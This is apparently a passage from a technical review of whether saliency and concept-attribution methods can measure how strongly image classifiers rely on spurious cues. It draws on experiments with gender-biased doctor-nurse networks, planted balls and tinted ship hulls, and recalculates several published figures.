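M4 separates the balanced network from the other four, but it hardly distinguishes among those four. M4 is 37.5 for a gap of 3.7 points and 34.5 for a gap of 25.9. A user who tolerates a gap of up to ten points could not choose an M4 cutoff that accepts the 3:1 network and rejects the 0:1 network.

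Across the five networks, the Pearson correlation with the accuracy gap is about 0.66 for M1, 0.39 for M2, 0.82 for M3 and 0.56 for M4. These figures are calculated from the published table, since Tong and Kagal report no correlations. With only five networks, they are very uncertain. Even the highest, 0.82, has a conventional 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.99.

Individual pictures show the same weakness. Two of the networks that favoured male doctors produced heatmaps centred on the face of the same male nurse, but classified him differently. In the sports pictures, a network that strongly associated women with volleyball still classified a female basketball player correctly, with a heatmap centred on her face. The heatmaps did not show whether the face had decided the classification.

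Tong and Kagal wanted to estimate the accuracy gap, and the metrics failed to do that. The metrics might still track how much a network relies on gender, which can differ from the gap and is what Grad-CAM and TCAV are supposed to describe. Tong and Kagal acknowledge that a heatmap may indicate bias even if the prediction would have been the same without it. But they used ordinary photographs and did not create versions with the gender changed, so we can't tell from their data whether the metrics track reliance any better than they track the gap.

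### Why the best metric is little help

M3 has the highest correlation and ranks the networks almost correctly, with only the two most biased swapped. But calculating it requires the class and gender of the person in every picture, and anyone who has those labels can calculate the accuracy gap directly from all the pictures. M3 is essentially the same gap restricted to the 16 to 20% of pictures whose heatmaps indicate bias, so the two are expected to be correlated. Tong and Kagal wanted explanations to replace such labels, but M3, the metric that works best, still requires them.

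The restriction also makes M3 imprecise, since each error rate is based on only 6 to 13 heatmaps. In the balanced network, 1 of the 6 heatmaps that indicated bias for female doctors came from a wrong prediction. If 2 of the 6 had, M3 would have risen from 10.8 to 19.2, and the balanced network would have ranked above both the 3:1 and 1:3 networks.

Chance also pushes M3 upwards, because the formula counts every difference as positive. If men and women in the balanced network had exactly the same error rate, M3 would still average roughly 17 with groups this small. The published values for the three middle networks are 10.8, 15.7 and 17.6, so M3 doesn't distinguish any of them from a network without gender bias. It only detects the two extreme cases, in which the training data contained no female doctors or no male doctors.

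Getting 50 usable heatmaps per group instead of about ten would mean examining 250 to 310 per group, or more than 1,000 per network. Tong and Kagal acknowledge how much work this takes, and they judge all three heatmap metrics worse than labelling the pictures when there is only one cue.

### Errors in the published values

The balanced network's published accuracy gap of 2.0 should probably be 4.0. The network recognised 79.4% of male and 82.2% of female doctors, a difference of 2.8 points, and 77.3% of male and 72.1% of female nurses, a difference of 5.2. These differences average 4.0, and the same calculation reproduces the other four published gaps. With this correction, the correlations for M1, M2 and M4 fall slightly, to 0.64, 0.33 and 0.50, and the one for M3 stays at 0.82.

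A gap of 4.0 would make the balanced network at least as biased as the 3:1 network, which has a gap of 3.7. The 3:1 network does better on male doctors and female nurses, while the balanced one does better on female doctors and male nurses. Neither gap is clearly different from zero. The published accuracies are consistent with test groups of about 130 pictures each, and at that size an unbiased classifier would show an average gap of about 4 points by chance. Tong and Kagal also trained only one network per ratio, so we can't tell how much the gaps would vary with another random start.

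The heatmap counts for the 3:1 network contain a smaller error. The wrong predictions for its four groups add up to 11, but the published total is 13, so M1 for this network would be 5.5 instead of 6.5. With both corrections, the correlation between M1 and the accuracy gap is 0.73. M2 remains almost flat and M4 still ranks the 3:1 network above the 0:1 network, so the main conclusion does not depend on these errors.

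### Concept scores that do not separate the classes

The TCAV scores have a more serious problem that M4 does not show. In the 1:0 network, every training nurse was a woman, and the network often mistook male nurses for doctors. A step towards "men" should therefore raise the score for doctor and lower the score for nurse. But the TCAV score for "men" is 100% for doctors and 98% for nurses. In the 0:1 network, where every training nurse was a man, the scores are 62% and 61%. The scores change with the training data, but within each network they are nearly the same for both classes.

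M4 does not show this because it ignores the direction of each difference. Subtracting the "women" score from the "men" score for doctors, and the reverse for nurses, restores the direction, so that a positive result means a bias towards male doctors and female nurses. Averaged over the two classes, the results from 1:0 to 0:1 are 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 2.5. The corresponding accuracy gaps, with the same sign convention, are 19.4, 3.7, −4.0, −9.2 and −25.9. The concept scores therefore reflect almost none of the bias. This can happen because TCAV measures the effect of a concept on one class's score at a time. A step along the concept vector may raise both scores, but the decision depends on the difference between them.

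The scores for doctors alone better indicate the bias. The difference between "men" and "women" is 46, 39, 7, −33 and −32 for the five networks, and its sign correctly shows the direction of the bias in the four skewed ones. The size of the difference is still misleading, since it grows only from 39 to 46 while the accuracy gap grows from 3.7 to 19.4.

The scores also do not fit the procedure Tong and Kagal describe. They fitted the vector for "men" with pictures of women as the negative examples, and the vector for "women" with pictures of men. The two vectors should then point in nearly opposite directions, so if a step along one raises a picture's class score, a step along the other should lower it. The two TCAV scores should therefore add up to about 100%, but the published pairs add up to between 149% and 174%.

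Tong and Kagal also weakened the usual TCAV safeguard. They repeated the fitting only 10 times and kept scores that failed the significance test, reasoning correctly that a failed test does not prove that the concept and the class are independent. As a result, some of the lower scores, such as 54% and 56%, may be noise.

### Pictures that define a concept

Each concept consisted of 100 pictures from Google image search. Tong and Kagal chose pictures of people in various occupations and sports so they could use the same concepts for different tasks. They had first tried Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of portraits that Kim and colleagues recommend for fairness analysis. The results were poor because the portraits show only heads, while the pictures of doctors and athletes often show whole bodies.

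The replacement pictures were also biased, since most of the people in them were white. According to Tong and Kagal, this raised the gender scores for the volleyball class but not for the basketball class, because the concept vectors measured race and gender together. A user could easily mistake the result for a gender bias in the network. To spot the mistake, the user would need to know the race of the people in the concept pictures, which is again the kind of label that explanations were supposed to make unnecessary.

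Tong and Kagal suggest designing explanation methods for specific uses. A later paper from their group, *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026), studies models built to first translate an image into concepts people can understand.

### Two cues in one network

Heatmaps might still save work when there are several possible cues, because one heatmap can show any of them. To test this, Tong and Kagal trained a network on basketball and volleyball players, using training data with two equally strong biases. Most of the basketball players were men, and just as many wore red jerseys.

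Most of the heatmaps centred on the jersey and shorts, and few on the face or head. They correctly showed the stronger cue, since jersey colour also caused the larger accuracy gap. But they largely hid the effect of gender, which was hard to estimate from the few remaining heatmaps, even though both cues were equally common in the training data.

The result also depends on what people suspect beforehand. As Tong and Kagal point out, most people would not suspect bias from a heatmap centred on a jersey, because clothing is a reasonable way to tell two sports apart. Tong and Kagal counted it as biased only because they knew about the red jerseys. A heatmap cannot show whether the network used the jersey's colour or its cut.

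### The cost of a labelled audit

The alternative to explanations is an audit, in which people label test pictures for the cue and calculate the accuracy gap directly. Tong and Kagal estimate that judging one heatmap takes about as much effort as labelling one picture for one cue, but the labels can be reused for every network, while heatmaps must be made and judged anew for each. They had to judge 1,000 heatmaps for the five doctor-nurse networks. Gender labels for the 200 underlying pictures would have given a rough accuracy gap for all five.

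TCAV does not require anyone to judge individual heatmaps, but someone has to collect the concept pictures. The gender test used 200 pictures, 100 for each concept, and the trouble with cropping showed that pictures collected for one task do not always suit another. Tong and Kagal conclude that collecting them takes about as much effort as building an audit set.

Audits need many more pictures as the number of cues grows. With two classes and two cues that each take two values, there are 8 subgroups. With five such cues there are 64, which at 200 pictures each means 12,800 pictures. Tong and Kagal consider such balanced sets infeasible in practice. Heatmaps would have an advantage if they showed several cues at once, but in the test with jerseys and gender they mostly showed one.

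Public audit sets now let many users reuse the same labels. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, labelled 50,000 people in 32,000 pictures for 52 classes, including doctor, and for 13 attributes such as perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone. Trained annotators first discarded about 80% of the candidate pictures, then drew a box around each relevant person and assigned a class. They could assign a second class in ambiguous cases, such as a person in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone, because an annotator's own skin tone can affect the judgement.

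An audit only covers the attributes that someone has thought to label, just as Grad-CAM depends on the list of suspicious features and TCAV on the choice of concepts. Tong and Kagal add that people would overlook biases that affect the whole picture, such as lighting or image quality, because they expect a heatmap to highlight an object. Lighting is also difficult to represent with a set of concept pictures, but it is easier to label. Gustafson and colleagues recorded the lighting on each person, so users of their pictures can compare a network's accuracy on well-lit and poorly lit people without any explanation method.

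## Estimating the degree from saliency maps

Tong and Kagal's heatmap metrics depend on a person deciding whether each heatmap indicates bias. When experimenters plant a cue, they know where it is in every image, so a program can calculate how much of each saliency map falls on it. This measure needs no human judgement, and because it is continuous, it could in principle rise gradually with a model's reliance on the cue.

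### From a map to a number

Researchers start with a set of images and a mask for each one that marks the cue's region, such as a box around the ball. They compute a saliency map for each image, reduce it to a single number, and average the numbers over the images. To compare two models, they repeat this for the second model with the same images and saliency method. They usually include only images that the model classifies correctly, so that its mistakes do not count against the saliency method, but this also excludes the images that the cue causes the model to misclassify.

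Let $R_p$ be the map's value at pixel $p$, and let $C$ be the set of pixels in the cue's region. The attribution mass, which Schaaf and colleagues call relevance mass accuracy, is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the region:

$$\mathrm{Mass}(C) = \frac{\sum_{p \in C} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the values. If the region has $K$ pixels, one takes the $K$ pixels with the highest values in the whole map, $T_K$, and calculates what share of them lie in the region:

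$$\mathrm{Rank}(C) = \frac{|T_K \cap C|}{K}$$

Suppose a picture has 100 pixels, 10 of which show a ball. If the map has a value of 5 at each ball pixel and 1 everywhere else, the mass on the ball is 50/140, or 0.36. The rank accuracy is 1, because the ten highest pixels are all on the ball. If ten background pixels instead have a value of 6 and the other 80 have 0, the mass on the ball rises to 50/110, or 0.45, but the rank accuracy falls to 0.

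An uninformative map, with the same value everywhere or random values, would have a mass of about 0.10 on this ball and a rank accuracy of 0.10 on average, because the ball covers 10% of the picture. Both numbers therefore have to be compared with the region's share of the image. A mass of 0.3 is high for a ball that covers 5% of a picture, but is expected by chance for a cat that covers 30%.

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) interprets the mass as the probability that a pixel lies in the region when it is drawn at random, with chances proportional to the map's positive values. It uses mosaics of four photographs, two of them from the target class, so an uninformative map scores 0.5. The scores for one network depended on how the photographs were arranged, and tended to be higher when the two from the target class were next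 to each other. The position of a cue can therefore affect the measurement, which is a reason to vary it from image to image.

The reading also depends on how the map is processed. Some methods produce negative values or separate values for each colour channel. For maps with three channels, Schaaf and colleagues square the values and add them up, whereas Yang and Kim, and Arias-Duart and colleagues, keep only the positive values. In the first example above, squaring would raise the mass on the ball from 0.36 to 0.74, even though the network and its map stay the same.

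The third common number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), does not use the cue's region. It measures how quickly the output falls as a program destroys the picture, starting with the parts that have the highest values in the map. If $x^{(p)}$ is the picture after $p$ steps and $f$ is the model's output for the class, then

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{1+P}\sum_{p=0}^{P}\Big(f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(p)}\big)\Big)$$

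Schaaf and colleagues use 100 steps, each of which fills a square of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. If the output fell from 1 to 0 at the first step, the AOPC would be 0.99. It would be about 0.5 if the output fell halfway through, and 0 if the output never changed. To see whether a map contains any information, one compares its AOPC with the AOPC from destroying squares in random order.

### A ball and an apple tree

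Schaaf and colleagues tested all three numbers on the networks they had trained with a ball in every cat picture. They used four saliency methods: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Score-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Score-CAM resembles Grad-CAM but weights each feature map by its effect on the class score, not by gradients. LRP passes the class score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions.

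In the networks trained without balls, the mass on the ball was about 0.05 to 0.1. Training with balls raised it to 0.3 to 0.8, depending on the network and the method. This increase was statistically significant for both networks and all four methods. The mass on the cat fell from 0.7–0.9 to 0.2–0.5, while the mass on the dog in dog pictures stayed about the same.

The increase was larger for EfficientNet than for MobileNet. EfficientNet also lost more accuracy when the balls were missing, 25 points compared with 17. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that MobileNet is less biased. The two measures agree, but with only two networks they would agree half the time by chance. The networks also differ in design, which can affect a saliency map regardless of bias. Testing whether the mass rises with reliance would require several networks of the same design with different degrees of bias.

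The attribution mass usually differed by 0.1 to 0.2 between the four methods. The AOPC differed far more, as the table shows. The last column gives the AOPC for squares in random order.

| Network and class | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet trained with balls, cats | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| EfficientNet trained without balls, cats | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
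| MobileNet trained with balls, cats | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| MobileNet trained without balls, cats | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| EfficientNet trained with apples only on trees, apples | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| EfficientNet trained with apples on varied backgrounds, apples | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

For the EfficientNet trained with balls, the AOPC for cats is 0.72 with Integrated Gradients and 0.12 with Grad-CAM. Each method ranks this network above the MobileNet trained with balls. But using Grad-CAM for EfficientNet and Integrated Gradients for MobileNet would give 0.12 and 0.35, which reverses the ranking. An AOPC value therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which method produced it, and no one has established how much accuracy loss a given value corresponds to.

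Another problem is that a region can have a large share of the attribution even though the prediction barely depends on it. In the biased EfficientNet, most of the attribution mass for dog pictures was on the dog, yet destroying the highest-valued squares hardly changed the output (the AOPC was at most 0.01 for every method). Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the network detects a ball and otherwise outputs "dog", so it needs little evidence from the dog itself.

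The last two rows of the table come from a second experiment, in which the cue was the background. Schaaf and colleagues pasted five kinds of fruit onto photographs of plates, desks, apple trees and other settings. In the biased training set, apples appeared only on apple trees. The masks marked the fruit instead of the cue, so a bias should reduce the mass on the apple. After biased training, EfficientNet's mass on the apple was about 50 points lower and its rank accuracy was about 30 points lower. MobileNet also showed a clear drop.

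Training with balls raised the AOPC for cats, but training with apple trees lowered it for apples, from 0.63 to 0.01 with Integrated Gradients. The biased network scored even lower than when the program destroyed squares in random order. According to Schaaf and colleagues, this is because the network relies on the whole background, and enough of the tree remains after the program has destroyed many small squares. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a hundred such squares would cover at most 16% of the area. A low AOPC can therefore mean that the model doesn't rely on a small object or that it relies heavily on a large background.

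The fruit experiment also shows that a statistically significant shift is not enough to identify a bias. Schaaf and colleagues compared the biased and unbiased EfficientNets on the four other fruits, which had no planted cue. The difference in mass or rank accuracy was significant at the 5% level in 13 of 16 comparisons with Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, but in only one of 16 with LRP and Integrated Gradients. Learning the tree cue for apples may have changed how the network recognises other fruits, but a user who did not know about the trees could suspect bias in the wrong classes. The shift was much larger for apples than for any other fruit, so its size was a better indicator of the biased class than its significance.

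Schaaf and colleagues found LRP and Integrated Gradients the most stable of the four methods. But Arias-Duart and colleagues found that, in their mosaics, Integrated Gradients maps hardly depended on which class they asked about, while Grad-CAM and LRP were consistently reliable. A method can evidently be good at locating a planted cue but poor at separating the evidence for different classes. Schaaf and colleagues advise against relying on a single metric or on visual inspection.

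### A dog in some of the scenes

Yang and Kim came closer to testing a gradual change with their ten scene networks, which share a design. They pasted the dog into one kind of training scene for the first network and into all ten kinds for the last. They then asked whether the attribution to the dog fell as the dog became less useful for telling scenes apart.

They rescaled every map to values between 0 and 1 and averaged the values over the dog's pixels. Let $G(f)$ be the mean of these averages over all correctly classified pictures for network $f$. Different saliency methods use different scales, and a method that always returned zero would appear to handle an irrelevant dog perfectly. Yang and Kim therefore used the difference between two networks, which they call the model contrast score:

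$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_1) - G(f_2)$$

Here $f_2$ is the tenth network, for which the dog was uninformative. As a separate check, Yang and Kim compared a network trained to recognise the pasted objects with one trained to recognise the scenes. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, chance level, but did not affect the second's. For this extreme contrast, the concept method TCAV had the highest score, closely followed by Grad-CAM. They also calculated the score for randomly placed masks to see how much the two networks' maps differ anywhere in the picture.

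TCAV and Grad-CAM also did best across the ten scene networks. Their scores closely followed the loss of accuracy when Yang and Kim removed the dog from pictures of bamboo forest. The other saliency methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, changed much less from one network to the next. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, barely changed and always showed the dog's edges.

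The networks fell into two groups, one that relied on the dog and one that did not, rather than a gradual series, so this is weak evidence that Grad-CAM can measure a degree of reliance. The first six networks lost 14 to 21 points of accuracy, in no regular order, and the other four lost almost nothing. With roughly 100 test pictures of bamboo forest, the differences among the first six could easily be due to chance.

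Yang and Kim summarise each method by its correlation with the accuracy loss, but here a method can have a high correlation without being sensitive to degree. A method that returned 1 for each of the first six networks and 0 for the others would have a correlation of 0.97, calculated from the published accuracies. A method whose values fell in equal steps from the first network to the tenth would reach 0.87, although the accuracy loss does not decline steadily. Yang and Kim designed the test to find methods that give too much weight to features known to matter less, and they do not claim to measure absolute importance.

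In another test, they adjusted the pixels of a dog picture until adding the dog to a scene hardly changed any of the network's class scores. In one example, the scores changed by 0.2 in total, compared with an overall size of 31.9. If a method estimates reliance, adding such a dog should hardly change the attribution to the dog's region. This was often true of plain gradients and Grad-CAM. With most of the other methods, the attribution changed by more than 10% in over 80% of the pictures, usually upwards.

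Plain gradients did well on this test but distinguished the networks poorly, so a method can correctly ignore an irrelevant object and still fail to show how much a relevant one matters. Of the saliency methods Yang and Kim tested, only Grad-CAM did well at both.

### Painted hulls

Mohammad and Younis provide a series in which reliance varies by degrees. Their *HullProbe* paper mainly measures reliance by swapping parts between ships, but an appendix compares saliency maps with flip rates. The planted cue was a red or blue hull tint, which was unrelated to the label in the test images.

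One of the five training methods was ordinary training, and the other four aim to reduce reliance on a cue such as the colour:

- SUBG drops training images until every combination of class and colour is equally common.
- JTT trains a network twice and gives extra weight the second time to images that the first network got wrong.
- GroupDRO concentrates on the combination of class and colour with the highest loss.
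- DFR keeps the ordinary network's features and retrains only its last layer on balanced data.

Three random starts for each method gave 15 networks. For each network, Mohammad and Younis calculated the attribution mass on the hull over 120 correctly classified images. They also changed the hull's colour and recorded the flip rate. The table gives the averages.

| Training method | Flip rate | Mass, Grad-CAM | Mass, Integrated Gradients | Mass, RISE |
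|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.9% | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| JTT | 34.3% | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| SUBG | 33.5% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GroupDRO | 19.6% | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| DFR | 12.0% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The flip rate varies by 0.27 across the training methods, while the attribution mass varies by 0.05 for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients and not at all for RISE. The hull covers about 12% of the image, so an uninformative map would put about 12% of its attribution mass there. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients both put more than that on the hull, while RISE puts about 12%.

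We can learn little about the networks from the RISE result, because RISE assigns roughly the average output even to pixels without influence. If this common level is large compared with the differences between pixels, the mass on any region will be close to the region's share of the image. A fair test of RISE would require subtracting the common level before calculating the mass.

For the other two methods, the differences in attribution mass do not match the differences in reliance. Grad-CAM's mass differs by 0.04 between JTT and SUBG, whose flip rates are less than one point apart, but by 0.03 between ordinary training and DFR, whose flip rates are 27 points apart. With Integrated Gradients, DFR has a higher mass than SUBG, although DFR's flip rate is only about a third of SUBG's. The narrow range of masses would not be a problem by itself, because mass and flip rate are different quantities,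 and small differences in mass could still be informative if they were measured precisely.

One could object that the region contains more than the cue. The hull has a shape as well as a colour, and a network that no longer relies on the colour may still use the shape. A large mass on the hull could then describe the network correctly, but the map would still be unsuitable for estimating reliance on the colour. The same applies to most natural cues, such as a face, which shows a person's gender but also their age, expression and glasses. The ball beside the cat is unusual because the whole object is the cue.

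### Ranking compared with measuring

Mohammad and Younis point out that the small changes in Grad-CAM's mass can still correlate with worst-group accuracy. Across the five averages in the table, the mass has a correlation of about −0.67 with worst-group accuracy and about 0.65 with the flip rate. Five values are too few to rule out chance, but if the relationship is real, Grad-CAM would be of some use for ranking training methods. It puts 8 of the 10 pairs of methods in the right order, and one of its two mistakes is between ordinary training and JTT, whose flip rates are close.

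The saliency mass on the hull would be much less useful for measuring the degree of bias. A straight line fitted to the five averages rises by only about 0.01 in mass for every 10 points of flip rate. At a flip rate of zero, the line gives a mass of about 0.30, so a network that ignored the colour would still appear to rely on the hull, which covers only 12% of the image. A user who knew this line could try to convert mass into a flip rate, but the averages deviate from it by about 0.017, equivalent to an error of about 15 points.

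A user who tolerates a flip rate of up to 25% should accept the networks trained with GroupDRO and DFR and reject the rest. No cutoff on the Grad-CAM mass gives this result, because GroupDRO and DFR have masses of 0.33 and 0.31, while SUBG, with a flip rate of 33.5%, has a mass of 0.32. These masses are averages over three networks and 360 maps per training method, whereas a user usually has a single network to judge.

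### Presence and gradation

Saliency maps are much better at showing whether a network has learned a cue than at showing how much it relies on that cue. In a simple example from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lecture notes written with AI assistance, Birchfield (2026) trained one small network to distinguish cats from cars and a second on the same pictures with a 5-by-5-pixel white square in the corner of every car picture. The second network got 98% of the test pictures right when the cars had the square, but only 63% when they did not.

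On pictures with the square, the second network's Grad-CAM map always peaked inside the square, and the first network's never did. Gradient maps separated the networks almost as well, at 96% and 0%. Results so close to 0 and 100% show little about intermediate degrees of bias, and Birchfield did not train any networks with a weaker link between the square and the label. On pictures without the square, the second network's Grad-CAM map still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, so the peak reflects what the network has learned more than what is in the picture.

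In the experiment by Schaaf and colleagues, the large shift in attribution onto the ball is also a difference between networks trained with and without a cue. The ship networks were all trained on data with tinted hulls, and all relied on the colour to some extent. This difference in design explains why the attribution mass could rise severalfold in the first experiment and hardly change in the second. Yang and Kim set out to study intermediate cases, but most of their networks turned out to rely on the cue either fully or not at all.

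Even the presence of a bias is harder to see with natural cues, which have no clear outline and often have legitimate uses. In Tong and Kagal's study, the share of heatmaps that indicated gender bias was almost the same for the balanced network as for the most biased ones. Under good conditions, saliency maps can show a user that a network uses a hull's colour, but not whether repainting the hull would change 12% or 39% of its decisions.

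## Why saliency values do not grow with reliance

In the ship experiment, the flip rate more than tripled from one training method to another, while the attribution mass on the hull hardly changed. Several causes can produce such a result, and more than one can affect the same map.

### Rescaling hides the size of the effect

Suppose one network's map for the class cat adds up to 4 on the ball and 1 elsewhere, while another's adds up to 0.4 and 0.1. The attribution mass on the ball is 0.8 in both cases. Software often divides each map by its highest value before displaying it, which also makes the two maps look alike.

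If these values are exact contributions to the cat score, and the dog score is 0, removing the ball lowers the first network's cat score from 5 to 1 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.1. The probability of cat then falls by 26 percentage points in the first network and by 10 in the second. Neither network changes its prediction, but the rescaled maps hide this difference in probability. Raw values would preserve it, but they are hard to compare because, as noted earlier, one network can have larger scores throughout than the other and still make the same decisions.

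A share also depends on everything else in the picture. If the ball and the cat each add 1 to a network's score, the ball's share is 0.5. If the cat adds 3 and the ball adds 1 in another network, the ball's share is 0.25, although removing the ball lowers the score by 1 in both. A user can check for this problem by comparing the totals of the maps before rescaling them. If the totals differ widely between two networks, the ball can have the same share in both but affect their scores by different amounts.

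### The slope at one point is not the effect of removal

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the picture, while removing a cue is a large change. Take a network whose dog score is 0 and whose cat score comes entirely from a ball in the picture. Without the ball, the probability of cat is 0.50. With it, the probability is 0.88 if the ball adds 2 to the cat score and 0.998 if it adds 6. The network relies more on the ball in the second case, and the effect of removing it rises from 0.38 to 0.50. But the gradient of the probability with respect to the ball's intensity falls from 0.21 to 0.015, because softmax is almost flat at high probabilities. The gradient of the cat score before softmax would rise from 2 to 6.

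A network that can reach the same decision in two ways causes a different problem. Let $s$ be 1 if the picture shows a clear cat and 0 if it does not, and let $m$ be 1 if it shows a marker such as the ball and 0 if it does not. The output

$$f = s + m - s\,m$$

is 1 if at least one of them is present. In a picture with both, the gradient for the marker is $1 - s = 0$. Hiding only the marker leaves the output at 1, so single occlusion also gives it 0. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero moves $s$ and $m$ together from 0 to 1. At a point $\alpha$ along this path the gradient for the marker is $1-\alpha$, which averages to 0.5. In a picture without a clear cat, removing the marker lowers the output from 1 to 0, so there its effect is 1.

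Two other formulas also give an output of 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is:

| Model | Formula | Gradient for the marker | Effect of removing the marker | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | $s + m - s\,m$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each counts half | $0.5\,s + 0.5\,m$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | $s\,m$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The table is for a picture that shows both. Integrated Gradients gives the marker the same value in all three models, although removing the marker has no effect in one model and reduces the output to zero in another. The gradient matches the effect of removal here only because each formula is linear in $m$ when $s$ is fixed.

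Averaging over many pictures doesn't solve this. Suppose 90% of the pictures with a marker also show a clear cat, and the model needs only one of the two. Removing the marker then lowers the output by 0.1 on average, but the marker's average value from Integrated Gradients is 0.55. If only half of the pictures show a clear cat, the average drop is 0.5 and the average value is 0.75. RISE hides several parts at once, so it captures some of the marker's effect, but how much depends on the masks. If the masks leave the cat visible half the time, the output is on average 0.5 higher when the marker is visible than when it is hidden. The difference falls to 0.2 if they leave the cat visible 80% of the time.

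One can test whether the marker and the animal are redundant by hiding the marker alone, the animal alone, and then both. If the output falls only when both are hidden, a low saliency value for the marker does not mean that the network ignores it.

The choice of baseline can also remove a cue from the map. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of black jets where Integrated Gradients, with the usual black baseline, marks the jets as unimportant even though the network is classifying them. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is zero for a black pixel. A planted black square would therefore get a value of zero however much the network relied on it. Repeating the calculation with a white baseline would expose the problem.

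Salek and Enguehard also trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, using each point's horizontal and vertical position. Far from the boundary between the groups, the network's output was nearly constant, but Integrated Gradients gave some of these points much larger values than others. Completeness allows this because it fixes only the sum of a point's values. For example, 3 and −2 have the same sum as 0.6 and 0.4. An attribution mass based on absolute or squared values would be much larger for the first pair, even though the output is the same.

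### A region can contain several properties

A saliency map assigns values to parts of an image, but most cues are properties of what appears there. This is why the highlighted faces in the doctor-nurse test were ambiguous. Suppose two networks both rely on the area around the mouth, one to detect a beard and the other to detect a smile. Their maps could be identical, even though replacing a man with a smiling woman might change the decision of only one of them. Changing one property at a time would separate the two cases, which a saliency map could not do however precise it was.

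Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, name colour casts and background textures among the simple features that networks often use as shortcuts. A colour cast covers the entire picture, as does blur, so the attribution mass on the region of such a cue is 1 for every network, whether or not the network relies on it.

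Delzer and Bender also tested Spectral Relevance Analysis, which automatically groups the heatmaps of many pictures by similarity so that a person can inspect each group and label its cue once. The method had difficulty with complex features and with data in which few pictures broke the link between cue and label. Because it groups pictures by patterns in their maps, two decision strategies that produce similar maps will tend to end up in the same group.

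A map can also mark the right kind of object in the wrong place. To detect this error, we have to know what each pixel contributes, which is rarely possible with a trained network. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses a synthetic task in which circular frames count towards one class and square frames towards the other, so the correct contributions follow from the task. But a trained network only approximates the task, so some of the disagreement between the map and the correct contributions may come from the network.

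In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) avoided this by setting all the weights of a small convolutional network by hand. The network's input images are three-by-three grids of simple patterns, and each class requires certain patterns to be present or absent at certain positions. Because they chose the weights, they could trace each class score back to the pixels and calculate the attribution each pixel should receive. They then compared the maps from 14 attribution methods with these values.

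When a picture contained a required pattern at the right position and extra copies elsewhere, Grad-CAM highlighted all the copies, even though the network's last layers ignored the extra ones. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for all positions, so it cannot show that a pattern matters in one place but not in another. If a photograph contained two balls and only the one beside the cat affected the decision, Grad-CAM could highlight both, making the attribution mass on balls too high.

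### A missing cue can decide the outcome

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures with sheep. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often classified their sheep as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. A user who saw this map might conclude that the network had misread the animal's shape or wool, but the missing square caused the error.

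Saliency methods can give an absent cue a value of zero, as a small calculation shows. Let $r$ be the redness of the corner, from 0 to 1, and let the network detect the red square with $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.5)$. The score for cow is $1 - 2p$, which is 0 when the corner is fully red. In a picture without the square, the corner might have a redness of 0.3, so $p$ is 0 and the score is 1. Making the corner slightly redder leaves $p$ at 0, so the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero at every step from a black baseline to the picture, so Integrated Gradients gives the corner a value of zero. Covering the corner with a grey square does not change the output either. Only adding the red square would lower the score. Because software stretches every map to the full range of colours, another part of the picture, such as the sheep, will still appear bright.

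In the hand-built network, one class requires a certain pattern to be absent from four positions. None of the 14 methods fully showed this requirement. Brandt and colleagues explain that most methods do not pass values back through a ReLU that was inactive for the picture. The same happens in the calculation above.

However, the map is not always empty when the cue is absent. In Birchfield's network, trained with a white square in the corner of every car picture, Grad-CAM usually peaked in the corner even when the square was missing, possibly because a feature map responded to the plain corner itself. Grad-CAM may therefore mark a missing cue in one network and not in another, which is another reason its values are hard to use as a measure of reliance.

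Bacha and George suggest examining the training pictures instead. For the misclassified sheep picture, they calculate how each of the network's weights would have to change to reduce the loss, and they do the same for every training picture. The cosine of the angle between the two sets of changes measures how similar their directions are. If they are similar, learning from the training picture also reduces the loss on the misclassified one. The gradient of the cosine with respect to the training picture's pixels gives a new saliency map. The most influential training pictures showed sheep with a red square, and their maps highlighted the square.

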